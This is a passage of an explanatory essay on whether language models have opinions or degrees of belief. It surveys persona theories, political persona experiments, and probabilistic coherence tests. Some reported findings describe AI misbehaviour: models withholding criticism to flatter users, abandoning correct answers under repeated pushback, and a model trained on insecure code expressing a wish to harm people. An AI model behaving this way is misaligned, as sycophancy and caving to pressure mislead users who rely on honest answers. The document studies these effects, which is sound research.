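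Shanahan and colleagues deny that there is a true voice behind the characters a model plays, and think it makes little sense to speak literally of the model's own beliefs. But they were writing mainly about base models, which have had no training beyond predicting text.

### How training fixes a default character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to trained assistants such as Claude, the model made by their employer, Anthropic. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters while it learns to predict text, and that later training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. If developers reward reply y to message x, the model becomes more likely to play the sort of character who would say y in response to x. In the strictest version of the idea, training works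 like Bayes' theorem applied to characters c:

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) × P(c | x).

Marks and colleagues consider this strict version somewhat too strong, but the looser idea explains some odd results. Models trained to use archaic names for birds also began to say that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the nineteenth century. Models trained to write insecure computer code began to express a wish to harm people, but not if the training prompts had explicitly asked for insecure code, since writing bad code on request is not a sign of bad character.

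If this account is right, a trained assistant's opinions should stay the same when a change to the prompt gives no information about the speaker or the audience. They should change when the prompt suggests another speaker, and the new answers should fit together as one person's opinions would.

One result from Marks and colleagues fits poorly with a strict reading of this view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which the user promised to flip a coin and assign either a task that Claude likes or one that it strongly dislikes. In one version, the model continued the user's message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. The same tendency appeared across 50 versions, while the base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had affected the words the model wrote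 for the user. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is, and don't think this kind of evidence settles the matter.

### Which answers have to agree

If opinions belong to characters, a consistency test has to compare answers from the same character, and it isn't obvious when two conversations involve the same one. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, whether or not it has a mind. Chalmers identifies these agents with virtual entities tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than with the model or the hardware that runs it.

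This matters greatly for tests that ask each question in a new conversation. If every conversation has its own quasi-agent, answers that give two rival candidates a 60% chance each of winning could come from two different agents, and a Dutch book against those answers would not show that either agent is incoherent. The Assistant that Marks and colleagues describe, in contrast, is one character who appears in many conversations, so its answers should agree across them. Developers presumably want that too, because users expect the same product each time.

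Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, criticizes Chalmers for focusing on the mechanics of these conversations and leaving out phenomenology, the study of experience. But for stated opinions, the mechanics are what matter, because they determine which answers have to agree with each other.

### Political opinions under assigned characters

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, had seven open models answer the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented people, with descriptions such as "a historian from Ankara who is specialized in the modern history of Turkish journalism". They then repeated the test with the label "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" added to every description. They also varied the wording of the prompt and the order of the options, so the effects of changing the character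 and changing the prompt's form can be compared directly.

The table shows average shifts on the test's social scale for the three largest models and one small one. A positive number is a shift towards the authoritarian end. The last two columns show distances without a direction.

| Model | Label "right-authoritarian" | Label "left-libertarian" | Rewording | Option order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +2.66 | −1.25 | 1.51 | 1.27 |
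| Llama 3.1 70B | +7.18 | −1.90 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +6.87 | −1.89 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +6.88 | −2.35 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

The right-authoritarian label moved answers about 13 times as far as rewording did in Llama 3.1 70B, but less than twice as far in Mistral. The role view therefore fits the large models much better than the small one. However, the last two columns are averages over many personas, so opposite changes in individual answers may have cancelled out.

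Descriptions without a political label also affected the answers. Business personas were further to the right on economics and historian personas further to the left. These differences were concentrated on a few relevant propositions, such as those about selling drinking water and land, which is a pattern that random instability would not produce.

Small models sometimes played their assigned roles badly. Three of the four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters moved right on economics when told to be left-libertarian, and Qwen2.5 7B moved 2.83 points. Perhaps the word "libertarian", which Americans associate with free markets, affected their answers and "left" did not, but the experiment can't confirm this.

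In every model, most personas without a political label still landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass, and a second collection of 20,000 personas gave a similar result. The invented people might really hold left-libertarian views, or the model's default opinions might influence its answers whatever persona it plays. Nobody knows how these people would vote, so we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

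All seven models predate 2025, although a small comparison with GPT-5.1 found shifts in the same directions. A more basic limit is that the prompts told the models to impersonate someone. An actor playing a monarchist will defend the crown whatever the actor's own politics. The experiment shows that models can express a character's opinions on request, but it does not establish whether their ordinary answers also come from a character.

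### Cues about the audience

The role view is more informative when nobody has asked the model to change character. In one informal experiment, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, estimated the probability that AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, would be solved before 2040. The prompt described the audience as a researcher or a policymaker, and in two of the four conditions it added that the model was trying to reassure them. The experimenter ran each condition in eight separate conversations. Adding the reassurance goal raised the probability by nearly 30% for both audiences, while the choice of audience made little difference. When the experimenter repeated the question within a conversation, the estimate drifted down if the prompt mentioned reassurance and up if it did not.

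Thirty-two answers from one model to one question are not much evidence, and every condition had an audience. The instruction to reassure also gave the model a reason to sound optimistic. But the prompt asked for a probability, and a reader who saw only the number would take it for an estimate.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence. Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear. The researchers took 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one condition, seven models commented on "the narrator's actions". In the other, they received the same post as a message from the user, with no further instruction. GPT-4.1 then classified whether each reply implied that the writer had behaved badly, and its labels agreed well with those of human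 annotators.

Models often dropped their criticism when the narrator became the user. The share of critical judgements they dropped ranged from 27.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. Changes in the other direction were rare, at 4.0% for Llama and 0% for Claude.

To check whether wording was responsible, Li, Menon and colleagues used five versions of the request to judge the narrator, such as "please evaluate" and "what do you think about". In the six models with reported figures, an average of 88% to 97% of the versions gave the majority judgement on a post. Claude's judgement under a single wording differed from its majority judgement about 3% of the time, whereas addressing the user changed about 26% of its judgements overall. The figures for Llama were about 6% and 41%. They did not vary the wording when the model addressed the user, and collected only one reply per post.

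Another weakness of the comparison is that the models were explicitly asked to judge the narrator but not the user. A reply that expressed no judgement counted as not finding fault, so some of the drop in criticism may be because the models weren't asked for it.

The experiment on the user's mood avoids this problem because it keeps the post the same and adds no instruction. The researchers added a note to the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) saying that the user had recently been feeling sad, angry, lonely, distressed, joyful, content or optimistic. Loneliness raised the share of withheld criticism by an average of 12.9 percentage points, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most sensitive, with rises of 17.1 to 25.0 points. The note hardly changed Claude's share, but it rose by 16.0 points when the user had mentioned feeling distressed earlier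 in the conversation.

Marks and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on the character the model is playing. They cite a study in which emotional conversations moved a model's internal activity away from the region associated with the Assistant and made it behave less like the Assistant. The user's distress might therefore lead the model to speak as a different character, such as a sympathetic friend.

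But the same speaker could be withholding its opinion out of tact. On 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions, a user's negative mood mostly led models to avoid taking a side, and rarely turned disagreement into agreement. When the user was angry, for example, the share of GPT-4o's disagreements that became noncommittal rose by 63.2 points. Someone who thinks a friend has behaved badly may likewise say nothing while the friend is upset, but still think so. Anyone who holds the role view therefore has to distinguish what a character thinks from what it will say to a particular listener.

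Pressure from the user has a similar effect on questions with correct answers. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, gave models mathematics problems and then replied "You are wrong" nine times, whatever the answer. The accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 41.0% to as low as 29.1%. When they repeated the question instead, its accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 2.8 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash is now an old model, and GPT-4o was steadier in the same tests. The change in accuracy can also understate how many answers changed, since some wrong answers become right.

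### Where the view has trouble

Some answers change when the list of options is reversed, even though the order gives the model no information about who is speaking or listening. The role view doesn't predict this. A user's remark about having had coffee reveals something about the user, but it is hard to imagine a character whose share price forecasts would depend on it.

Conflicts under one fixed instruction are harder to explain this way. Qwen answered "no" when asked whether a label was correct and also when asked whether it was incorrect. Nothing in the prompts suggested a change of speaker, and a sensible character would not hold both opinions.

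Marks and colleagues discuss an even clearer case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model confirmed the sum in its reasoning, began its reply by saying it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. They suggest the model had learned that the Assistant is knowledgeable, but also that it tends to answer "no" to simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions. They compare the model to an actor who has received inconsistent stage directions and fails to make the character believable. Other errors may come from the model's limited abilities, just as an author who thinks water boils at 50°C will write characters who think so too.

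This reply is plausible for arithmetic, where we know what a competent assistant would say, but it is less helpful for opinions. If supporters of the view can attribute every change of opinion to either a new character or a bad performance of the old one, no result could count against it. They need to say in advance which prompts change the character.

Another reply draws on the argument from 20 questions. If the prompt leaves the character open, separate conversations may draw different characters, whose answers may conflict by chance. But chance can't easily explain why Qwen's first-token answers included far more double rejections than double acceptances. If this reply is right, conflicts should also become rarer when related questions come up in the same conversation, because each answer narrows the range of possible characters. A drop in conflicts would be only weak evidence for this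 explanation, since a model could simply copy its earlier answers. Conflicts that persisted would be stronger evidence against it, and the arithmetic example shows a conflict within a single response.

### Separating a new character from an unstable answer

A change of character should affect many opinions at once. Someone who becomes more authoritarian on prisons, for example, will probably also change their views on schools and policing, whereas an answer that is merely unstable can change on its own. Researchers could test for this by asking about a whole set of issues each time they change the prompt, then comparing the pattern of changes with the patterns that known characters produce.

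Let μᵢ(c) be a model's average answer to question i when told to play character c, over many wordings and option orders. Let dᵢ be the change in its average answer to question i when a new sentence, such as "I've been feeling lonely", enters the prompt. If the sentence replaces character c with character c′, then for every question

dᵢ ≈ μᵢ(c′) − μᵢ(c).

The researchers would estimate the two characters from half of the questions and predict the changes on the other half. If the prediction succeeds, the sentence has probably changed the character. If the answers change in ways that no pair of characters predicts, they are more likely to be unstable. The researchers should also negate half of the propositions to rule out a general tendency to agree.

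Researchers could test whether the model has taken on a new character or the same character is being tactful. They could keep the information about the user's mood but ask for the judgement in a form the user will never see, such as a private note to a colleague. A tactful character would still criticise the user in the note. If the criticism disappeared there too, a change of character would be the better explanation.

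Bernardelle and colleagues already have much of the data needed to estimate characters, and the study by Li, Menon and colleagues includes suitable changes of mood, but neither team combined the two.

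## The view that models hold degrees of belief, imperfectly, as people do

On a third view, a language model has degrees of belief, and its answers reflect them with some distortion. Supporters point out that people's stated probabilities also conflict, yet we still say that people have beliefs. The view requires that the model actually has degrees of belief and that the distortion is regular enough for us to infer them from its answers.

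### What it means to say that a model is confident

Researchers often write that a model is, say, 75% confident in an answer. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask what such statements mean, whether they could be true, and whether current methods could establish them.

They argue first that researchers generally mean these statements literally. Researchers support them with measurements, as they would any factual claim, and two non-literal readings don't fit. "The model is 75% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*" isn't shorthand for a token probability, because researchers attribute confidence in claims about films and much else, not only in claims about which word comes next. Nor does it mean only that one can get a useful, calibrated number out of the model. Many of the people who developed the methods say they want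 models to be honest about their own confidence, and some warn that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if a model's own confidence can differ from the number it produces.

Some researchers, such as Andrews and Sarkar, decline to treat the probabilities they collect as beliefs. Researchers who do mean literally that a model has beliefs could still be wrong.

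Keeling and Street's second claim is that models plausibly have credences, although the evidence is inconclusive. They use "credences" to mean mental states that, together with desires, cause behaviour. Brains and computers could both have such states if a state counts as a credence because of what it does, not what it is made of. A model's reports of its own credences are poor evidence, because training on human text would teach it to produce such reports whether or not it had any. A better argument is that credences would explain what models can do. If a model finds its way around a simulated space by typing "move left" and "move right", and then describes the layout correctly, perhaps it has degrees of confidence about where things are. But it might instead be using statistical patterns in language, so the argument needs evidence against that explanation. Researchers can also use a model's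 internal activity to predict, better than chance, whether a sentence it is processing is true, but that information need not be a belief, let alone a degree of belief.

Their third claim is that the usual methods may fail to measure credences even if models have them. When a model writes "75%", chance decides which of several possible numbers it writes. Asking a hundred times gives a distribution of answers, but its shape depends on settings the user picks. The model computes a score xₖ for each token k, and the software turns the scores into probabilities at temperature T:

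pₖ = exp(xₖ/T) ÷ Σᵢ exp(xᵢ/T).

Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only likely tokens, and "yes" has a probability of 60% at a temperature of 1. That probability rises to 69% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 55% at 2. Changing the temperature changes how often the model answers "yes", but presumably not what it believes. Keeling and Street think researchers can avoid this problem by using a temperature of 1, the usual setting in training, and sampling from the full distribution. But they think we still lack a reason to believe that the resulting frequencies track a credence at all.

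People's reports of their own confidence also vary somewhat. Someone who is about 95% sure might say 93% one day and 97% the next, and both answers are still informative. But we trust people's reports partly because they usually fit what those people go on to do. A similar link between models' stated probabilities and their choices would give us more reason to trust those probabilities as reports of belief.

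### Whether a model ought to be coherent

Incoherence is a fault only in something that ought to be coherent. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether a language model is more like a person, who is irrational if they hold contradictory beliefs, or a toaster, to which the standards of rationality don't apply.

Hofweber and colleagues conclude that base models generally don't have beliefs, because their internal states don't have the function of being accurate. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that you are a head chef. The internal states of a base model have the function of helping it predict text, including false text. Even if the model contained a picture of the world, a false picture would serve this function better than a true one if it predicted the text more efficiently. Later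 training can change this if it rewards true answers, because the internal states then also have the function of being accurate. Connecting a model to a camera, or training it on text that developers selected for its truth, might have the same effect.

They admit that human raters can only reward what seems true to them. Raters also reward other qualities, such as helpfulness and concision. A model that drops its criticism of a story when the narrator turns out to be the user has probably learned to aim at something besides truth.

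Training text creates another difficulty because it contradicts itself. Suppose A's supporters write most of the training text about A's chances in an election, and B's supporters write most of the text about B's. A model that reproduced both bodies of text faithfully might give each candidate a 60% chance, which would be no mistake in predicting text. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, even when their evidence about it conflicts. Hofweber and colleagues therefore think that coherence is required of models trained for truthfulness but not of base models. Their argument about models trained for truthfulness relies on a 1998 result by James Joyce, which is close to the theorem of Predd and colleagues on accuracy.

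Most chat assistants have had both kinds of training, so both demands apply to them. When such a model contradicts itself, we cannot tell from the contradiction alone whether it has failed to hold consistent beliefs or correctly predicted contradictory text.

### From token probabilities to credences

A token probability is about which word comes next in a text, while a credence is about a proposition. To connect them, Hofweber and colleagues ask a model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the replies that agree, such as "yes", "sure" or "I couldn't agree more". They call this total as(p). The replies that disagree have the total ds(p). The model's credence in p is then

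cr(p) = as(p) ÷ (as(p) + ds(p)).

This extends the rescaling of first-token probabilities to every way of agreeing or disagreeing. Researchers can approximate the credence by counting only "yes" and "no", which is almost exactly how Li, He and Li read Qwen's answers. By this definition, Qwen often had a credence below one half in both a statement and its negation. The definition allows this because it doesn't require agreement with "not p" to be as probable as disagreement with p. Hofweber and colleagues regard that equality as a requirement of rationality, which a believer can fail to meet.

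Keeling and Street consider the same formula and reject it. Replies such as "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure" also express an attitude to the proposition, so there is no good reason to leave them out, but it is unclear how to include them. If a model gives 70% to "yes" and 12% to "probably", the 12% is the probability of the word, and there is no obvious way to combine it with the degree of confidence the word expresses. Hofweber and colleagues leave such replies out on purpose. They think "I am quite sure that p" combines agreement with a comment on one's own state of mind, and that whether the comment fits the credence is a separate question. That is reasonable for "I am quite sure", but less so for "probably", which expresses something short of full agreement.

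Prompt sensitivity is a bigger problem for the formula. A model may give "yes" one probability after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and another after "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", so the formula would assign it two credences in one proposition. Averaging over many wordings would give a single number, but Keeling and Street say we would still need a reason to think the average reflected a credence. The account also covers only what a model reveals by answering, so it doesn't work for a model that lies. If a model reasons before it answers, its first token is part of the reasoning rather than the answer.

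These objections count against the formula as a definition of credence, but it might still work as a way to measure credence. Doctors learn from a patient's rating of pain from 1 to 10, even though the rating does not define pain. But a measurement is more trustworthy when it agrees with other measurements of the same thing, and Qwen's token probabilities often disagreed with the probabilities it wrote.

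### Interpretationism and how much incoherence it allows

According to interpretationism, which Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett developed in different versions, a system believes whatever the best overall interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it. If a man runs towards a bus stop as a bus pulls in, we make sense of this by supposing that he wants to catch the bus and believes he still can. The desire and the belief need not be separate items in his brain. Chalmers applies a similar test when he attributes quasi-beliefs to chatbots, but he leaves open whether chatbots have minds.

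Economists have an exact version of this idea. Leonard Savage proved that if a person's choices satisfy certain axioms, we can represent that person as maximising expected utility with exactly one set of probabilities. Keeling and Street doubt that researchers mean this when they attribute credences to models, because the researchers mostly rely on the models' answers rather than their choices, and hope to learn how the models work inside.

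Savage's theorem derives degrees of belief only from choices that satisfy his axioms. People's choices sometimes break those axioms, so a theory that attributes degrees of belief to them has to tolerate some incoherence. Davidson thought we should interpret others as largely rational, but this leaves open how many lapses to allow.

One way to set a limit is to count what an interpretation assumes. Suppose a model forecasts 50 close two-candidate elections, and its probabilities for the two candidates always add up to 120%. We could interpret it as having coherent credences and overstating each by ten points. This interpretation uses 51 numbers, one credence for each election and one correction, to account for 100 answers. Now suppose the probabilities add up to 80% in one election and 130% in the next, with no pattern. We would need a separate correction for nearly every election, and the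 credences would explain no more than a list of the answers does. By this measure, the regularity of the errors matters more than their size, so a model whose totals were always 120% would be easier to interpret than one whose totals were scattered between 90% and 110%.

We also need an independent reason to accept the correction, because we could always invent a rule complicated enough to fit the answers. Psychologists who study human errors have proposed corrections with only one or two adjustable numbers and tested them on people.

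### How people go wrong

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people a description of a woman called Linda that fitted the stereotype of a feminist. The participants consistently thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In another experiment, people estimated that four pages of a novel contained more seven-letter words ending in "ing" than seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, although every word of the first kind has "n" as its sixth letter.

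We still say that these people have beliefs about Linda and about words. This shows only that incoherence alone does not rule out beliefs in a model. We attribute beliefs to people because of how they perceive, learn and act, not because they make mistakes about probability, and a random number generator is incoherent without having beliefs. To support the third view, the comparison would have to show that models and people make the same kinds of errors, which might suggest that a similar process produces them.

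Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose such a process for people. They suggest that people judge a probability by remembering or imagining a few cases and counting. Someone at a village fair might recall a single throw at a coconut, which hit the coconut and knocked it off its stick. Going by the count alone, they would judge that every throw succeeds, which is rash after one throw. The theory is that people hedge by adding β imaginary cases to each side of the count. In statistical terms, they start from a prior, an assumption about which probabilities are common, and here it is a Beta(β, β) distribution. If x out of N cases fit the description, the judgment is

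(x + β) ÷ (N + 2β).

With β = 1, the one remembered throw gives probabilities of 2/3 for "hit", 2/3 for "hit and knocked off" and 1/3 for "hit but not knocked off". The last two should add up to 2/3, but they add up to 1. The judgments are incoherent, but hedging makes them more accurate on average if β roughly matches how probabilities are distributed in the world.

Now let θ be the underlying probability, from which the person draws the cases. Over many judgments, the average answer is

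N/(N + 2β) × θ + β/(N + 2β).

With eight cases and β = 1, the average judgment is 0.8θ + 0.1, so an underlying probability of 0 becomes 0.1 and 1 becomes 0.9. The theory can also account for the error about Linda if people draw fewer cases for the more complicated description. If they draw eight cases for "bank teller", with θ = 0.20, and two for "feminist and bank teller", with θ = 0.18, their average judgments are 0.26 and 0.34.

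### The same tests on early models

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) looked for these patterns in four models that are now old: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 2. They used 24 pairs of events. Twelve were about the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold", and the rest were mostly about politics, society and technology, such as Britain and Greece each leaving the European Union by 2025. For each pair, A and B, they asked separately for the probability of each event and of combinations such as "A and B", "A or B" and "B and not A". The models had to reply with only a number.

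The researchers combined the answers into eight sums, each of which must be zero if the answers are coherent. The sums differ in how many more probabilities they add than they subtract. The table works through one example of each type, using the judgments that the Bayesian Sampler predicts with eight cases and β = 1. The underlying probabilities are 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for A and B together.

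| Sum that should be zero | Additions minus subtractions | Predicted judgments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0.50 + 0.42 − 0.26 − 0.66 | 0 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 1 | 0.50 + 0.26 − 0.66 | 0.10 |
| P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2 | 0.34 + 0.26 + 0.26 − 0.66 | 0.20 |

All four models' answers followed this pattern, as people's do. In each family, the larger model's answers deviated less from zero than the smaller model's, but no model was fully coherent.

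Zhu and Griffiths also asked each question five times at a temperature of 1. The answers varied most when their average was near one half and least when it was near 0 or 1. People's repeated judgments show the same pattern. The Bayesian Sampler also predicts it, because the variance of its judgments is N/(N + 2β)² × θ(1 − θ). With N = 8 cases and β = 1, the variance is 0.0200 when θ is 0.5 and 0.0072 when θ is 0.1.

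Neither pattern is very distinctive. Any set of numbers between 0 and 1 with an average of m has a variance of at most m(1 − m), so answers that average close to 0 or 1 cannot vary much, whatever produces them. Someone who answered 0.5 to every question would get sums of 0, 0.5 and 1 for the three examples in the table. Zhu and Griffiths point out this similarity, though neither people nor models answer 0.5 to every question. They also say their results fit equally well with an older theory in which people don't hedge but random noise corrupts the cases they draw.

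They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because of how models learn. A model that predicts text well, they argue, behaves as if it had inferred the hidden process behind the text and based its predictions on that:

p(next word | text) = ∫ p(next word | θ) p(θ | text) dθ.

If θ is the probability of the event in the question, the number the model writes would resemble the Bayesian Sampler's estimate. The formula comes from another of de Finetti's theorems, which applies to data whose order does not matter. Zhu and Griffiths concede that the order of words may matter. They also assume that the model reports θ truthfully, so the argument cannot be used to show that models report what they believe.

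The Bayesian Sampler rules out some errors. With the same number of cases for each question, the average judgments of an event and its negation are 0.8θ + 0.1 and 0.8(1 − θ) + 0.1, which always add up to 1. The theory can account for errors like the one about Linda, but not for a model that on average gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance. It also doesn't explain why Qwen so often rejected both a statement and its negation.

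### Newer models beside people

More recent studies have found less resemblance. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, gave GPT-5 a task that Americans had done shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each person had made 78 judgments of how likely Joe Biden or Donald Trump was to win particular states, such as "Biden wins Ohio and Missouri". GPT-5 was prompted to answer as each of 553 of these people, based on their age, gender, education and region.

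Some human participants rated a combination of events as more probable than both of its parts, and some gave probabilities for an event and its opposite that did not add up to 1, even though they answered those questions in the same block. GPT-5 sometimes rated a combination as more probable than one of its parts but never more probable than both, and its probabilities for opposites added up to almost exactly 1.

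GPT-5 was therefore more coherent than the people it was imitating, and it made a narrower range of errors. Those errors fit an early theory that borrows the mathematics of quantum mechanics, in which judging one event changes how a person judges the next. The theory allows a combination of events to be rated likelier than one of its parts but not both, and psychologists had to add noise to it to account for people's answers. The comparison favours GPT-5 in one way, because the people judged an election before it happened, while GPT-5 was trained long after the results were known.

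Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, found a difference between people and models that fits poorly with the Bayesian Sampler. They used 210 pairs of sentences, such as "A drought occurred in the region" and "The crops perished", and asked how likely the second was given the first, on a scale from 0 to 100. Between 25 and 30 people rated each pair. Eight models that reason before answering, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each pair 30 times.

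The models largely agreed with people about which results were very likely or very unlikely, but they gave far fewer ratings near the middle of the scale. The Bayesian Sampler pulls judgments towards the middle, so if it describes people correctly, these models form their ratings in some other way. In a follow-up with 30 of the pairs, a higher setting for reasoning effort did not significantly change any model's median rating. If reasoning worked like drawing more cases, we might have expected the ratings to move.

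The models' ratings also varied much less than people's, but this is weak evidence about the process, because the human ratings came from different people and each model's ratings came from asking the same model repeatedly. If one person could answer the same question afresh 30 times, their answers would probably vary less than those of 30 people.

Two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, resembled people more closely in Vitali and Banaji's *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026). The models read that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and estimated how likely each was to be the doctor. They then read that the man, or in other sessions the woman, had performed surgery, and estimated again. They also estimated what percentages of doctors and nurses perform surgery. Like people in an earlier study, the models revised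 their estimates roughly as Bayes' theorem requires.

But in at least 99% of sessions the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%, while people allowed that a few might. If no nurse performs surgery, the probability that the person who did so is the doctor must be 100%. Claude always gave that answer when it estimated the percentages first. When it estimated them last, its median probability that the person was the doctor was about 95%, which conflicts with the 0% it then gave for nurses. Question order also affected people's answers, but less strongly.

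In a second experiment, the models made similar estimates about a pilot and a flight attendant. They then rated someone who had heard that a man and a woman each performed surgery and said the man was more likely to be a doctor. People tend to use sex as evidence in their own estimates but condemn others who do the same, which Vitali and Banaji call Bayesian hypocrisy. On scales from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence, people's median ratings were 3 or 4, GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1.

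### A similar process or an imitation of human text

The hypocrisy result illustrates how a model could acquire a human inconsistency without estimating probabilities as people do. People probably condemn the speaker because the remark sounds sexist, and models can learn from text and human raters that people condemn such remarks. Conjunction errors could have a similar origin, since the training text contains many human judgments, including mistaken ones.

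Training on text can also produce errors that people don't make. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. A bias towards common numbers could also make a model's probabilities incoherent. For example, a model biased towards 0.3 might assign it to each of three equally likely outcomes, giving a total of 0.9 instead of 1.

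GPT-5's results fit neither explanation well. If its errors came from a process like people's, it should have made the same kinds of error as people. If it simply imitated human text, it should have been about as incoherent as people, especially when the prompts asked it to answer as particular people. Its later training or its reasoning may have removed most of the errors it would otherwise have copied, but this experiment was not designed to test that.

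The most direct way to test for imitation is to change the training text. Hofweber and colleagues propose training models from scratch on partly artificial text whose incoherence researchers control. If models trained on coherent text still made human errors, they could not have copied those errors from the text. In a related study by the same group, a model's probabilities followed the degree of incoherence in its training text. Hofweber and colleagues take this as a sign that norms of rationality have some effect on models, but imitation would also explain it.

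Researchers could ask an existing model about things nobody has written about, such as the habits of an imaginary animal described in the prompt. Errors copied from particular human judgments should then disappear, whereas the Bayesian Sampler predicts the same deviation, β/(N + 2β), for every topic. However, a model might have learned the human pattern well enough to extend it to new topics, so if the errors persisted, that would be weaker evidence for the Bayesian Sampler than their disappearance would be for copying.

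A more demanding test is possible because the same two numbers, N and β, determine both the sums and the variance. Suppose the sums with one extra addition average 0.10, and answers that average 0.5 have a variance of 0.020. Only N = 8 and β = 1 fit both figures. The theory then predicts that answers that average 0.26 will have a variance of 0.0128, and that no average will fall below 0.10. If a model had merely learned to avoid extreme numbers, there would be no particular reason to expect these results.

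Even if a model passed this test, the third view would still need evidence for the Bayesian Sampler's assumption that coherent probabilities lie behind the answers. Researchers could estimate N, β and the θ of each event in a set from some of the model's answers, then use these estimates to predict its answers to new combinations and new wordings. If the predictions were better than any based on the old answers alone, an interpretationist would have good reason to call those probabilities the model's credences. Keeling and Street take a credence to be a state that helps to cause behaviour, so to satisfy them, researchers would also have to find such a state inside the model and show that changing it changes the answers.

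## How far models' probabilities break the rules of probability

Supporters of all three views must explain why a model's answers conflict, so it matters how large the conflicts are and whether they follow a pattern. If wording produces the numbers, conflicts should be frequent and show little regularity. On the role view, answers given under one fixed instruction should mostly agree. If models report degrees of belief with some distortion, the errors should be regular enough to correct.

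### Early tests

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) ran an early set of tests in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looking for conflicts between answers that nobody could yet check for accuracy. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives only 40% for the group stage, at least one of the two numbers is wrong, although we can't tell which from the conflict alone.

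GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 failed simple consistency tests. When they forecast a sporting record for successive years, they sometimes predicted that it would get worse from one year to the next, which is impossible. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also sometimes more likely to grant bail to a suspect who had committed more crimes.

Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that is not a language model and plays chess far better than any person. It rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The rating should not change when a player makes the only legal move, but Leela's rating changed by more than 0.05 in 6.3% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.01%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after Black played the move Leela recommended. An average score may hide rare but serious contradictions like this one, even in a system that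 is excellent overall.

*Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) tested seven models, all now old, on claims whose truth is uncertain, such as whether left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ. GPT-4o wrote each claim along with its negation, a more specific version and a more general version, and the researchers checked them by hand. Six models rated 400 claims and GPT-4o rated 100. In the basic version of the test, each model gave each probability five times, and the researchers averaged the answers.

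The probabilities a model gives to a claim and its negation should add up to 100%. For GPT-4o mini, the total was off by more than ten points in 53% of pairs, the lowest share among the models. For Llama 3 8B, it was off by that much in 94% of pairs. Asking the models to think step by step made little difference.

The Bayesian Sampler is the theory that people estimate probabilities by counting a few imagined cases and then hedging. Under this theory, only variation between repeated answers could cause such failures. With eight cases and β = 1, that variation would put averages of five answers more than ten points off in at most about a quarter of pairs. The models therefore made errors that this version of the theory does not allow.

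Freedman and Toni's results on specific and general claims are harder to interpret. On average, the models rated the more specific claim as less probable than the original in only 58% of cases. But the researchers counted equal probabilities as failures, reasoning that the more specific claim always excludes some possibility that the original allows. The axioms of probability require only that the specific claim be no more probable than the original, so a model that rounds both to 70% is imprecise but not inconsistent.

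### Ten checks on forecasting questions

Paleka and colleagues extended the method to ten kinds of conflict and measured them all on one scale. They started with 242 questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. The answers became known between May and August 2024, after the training data of the tested models ended, so the researchers could also measure the models' accuracy.

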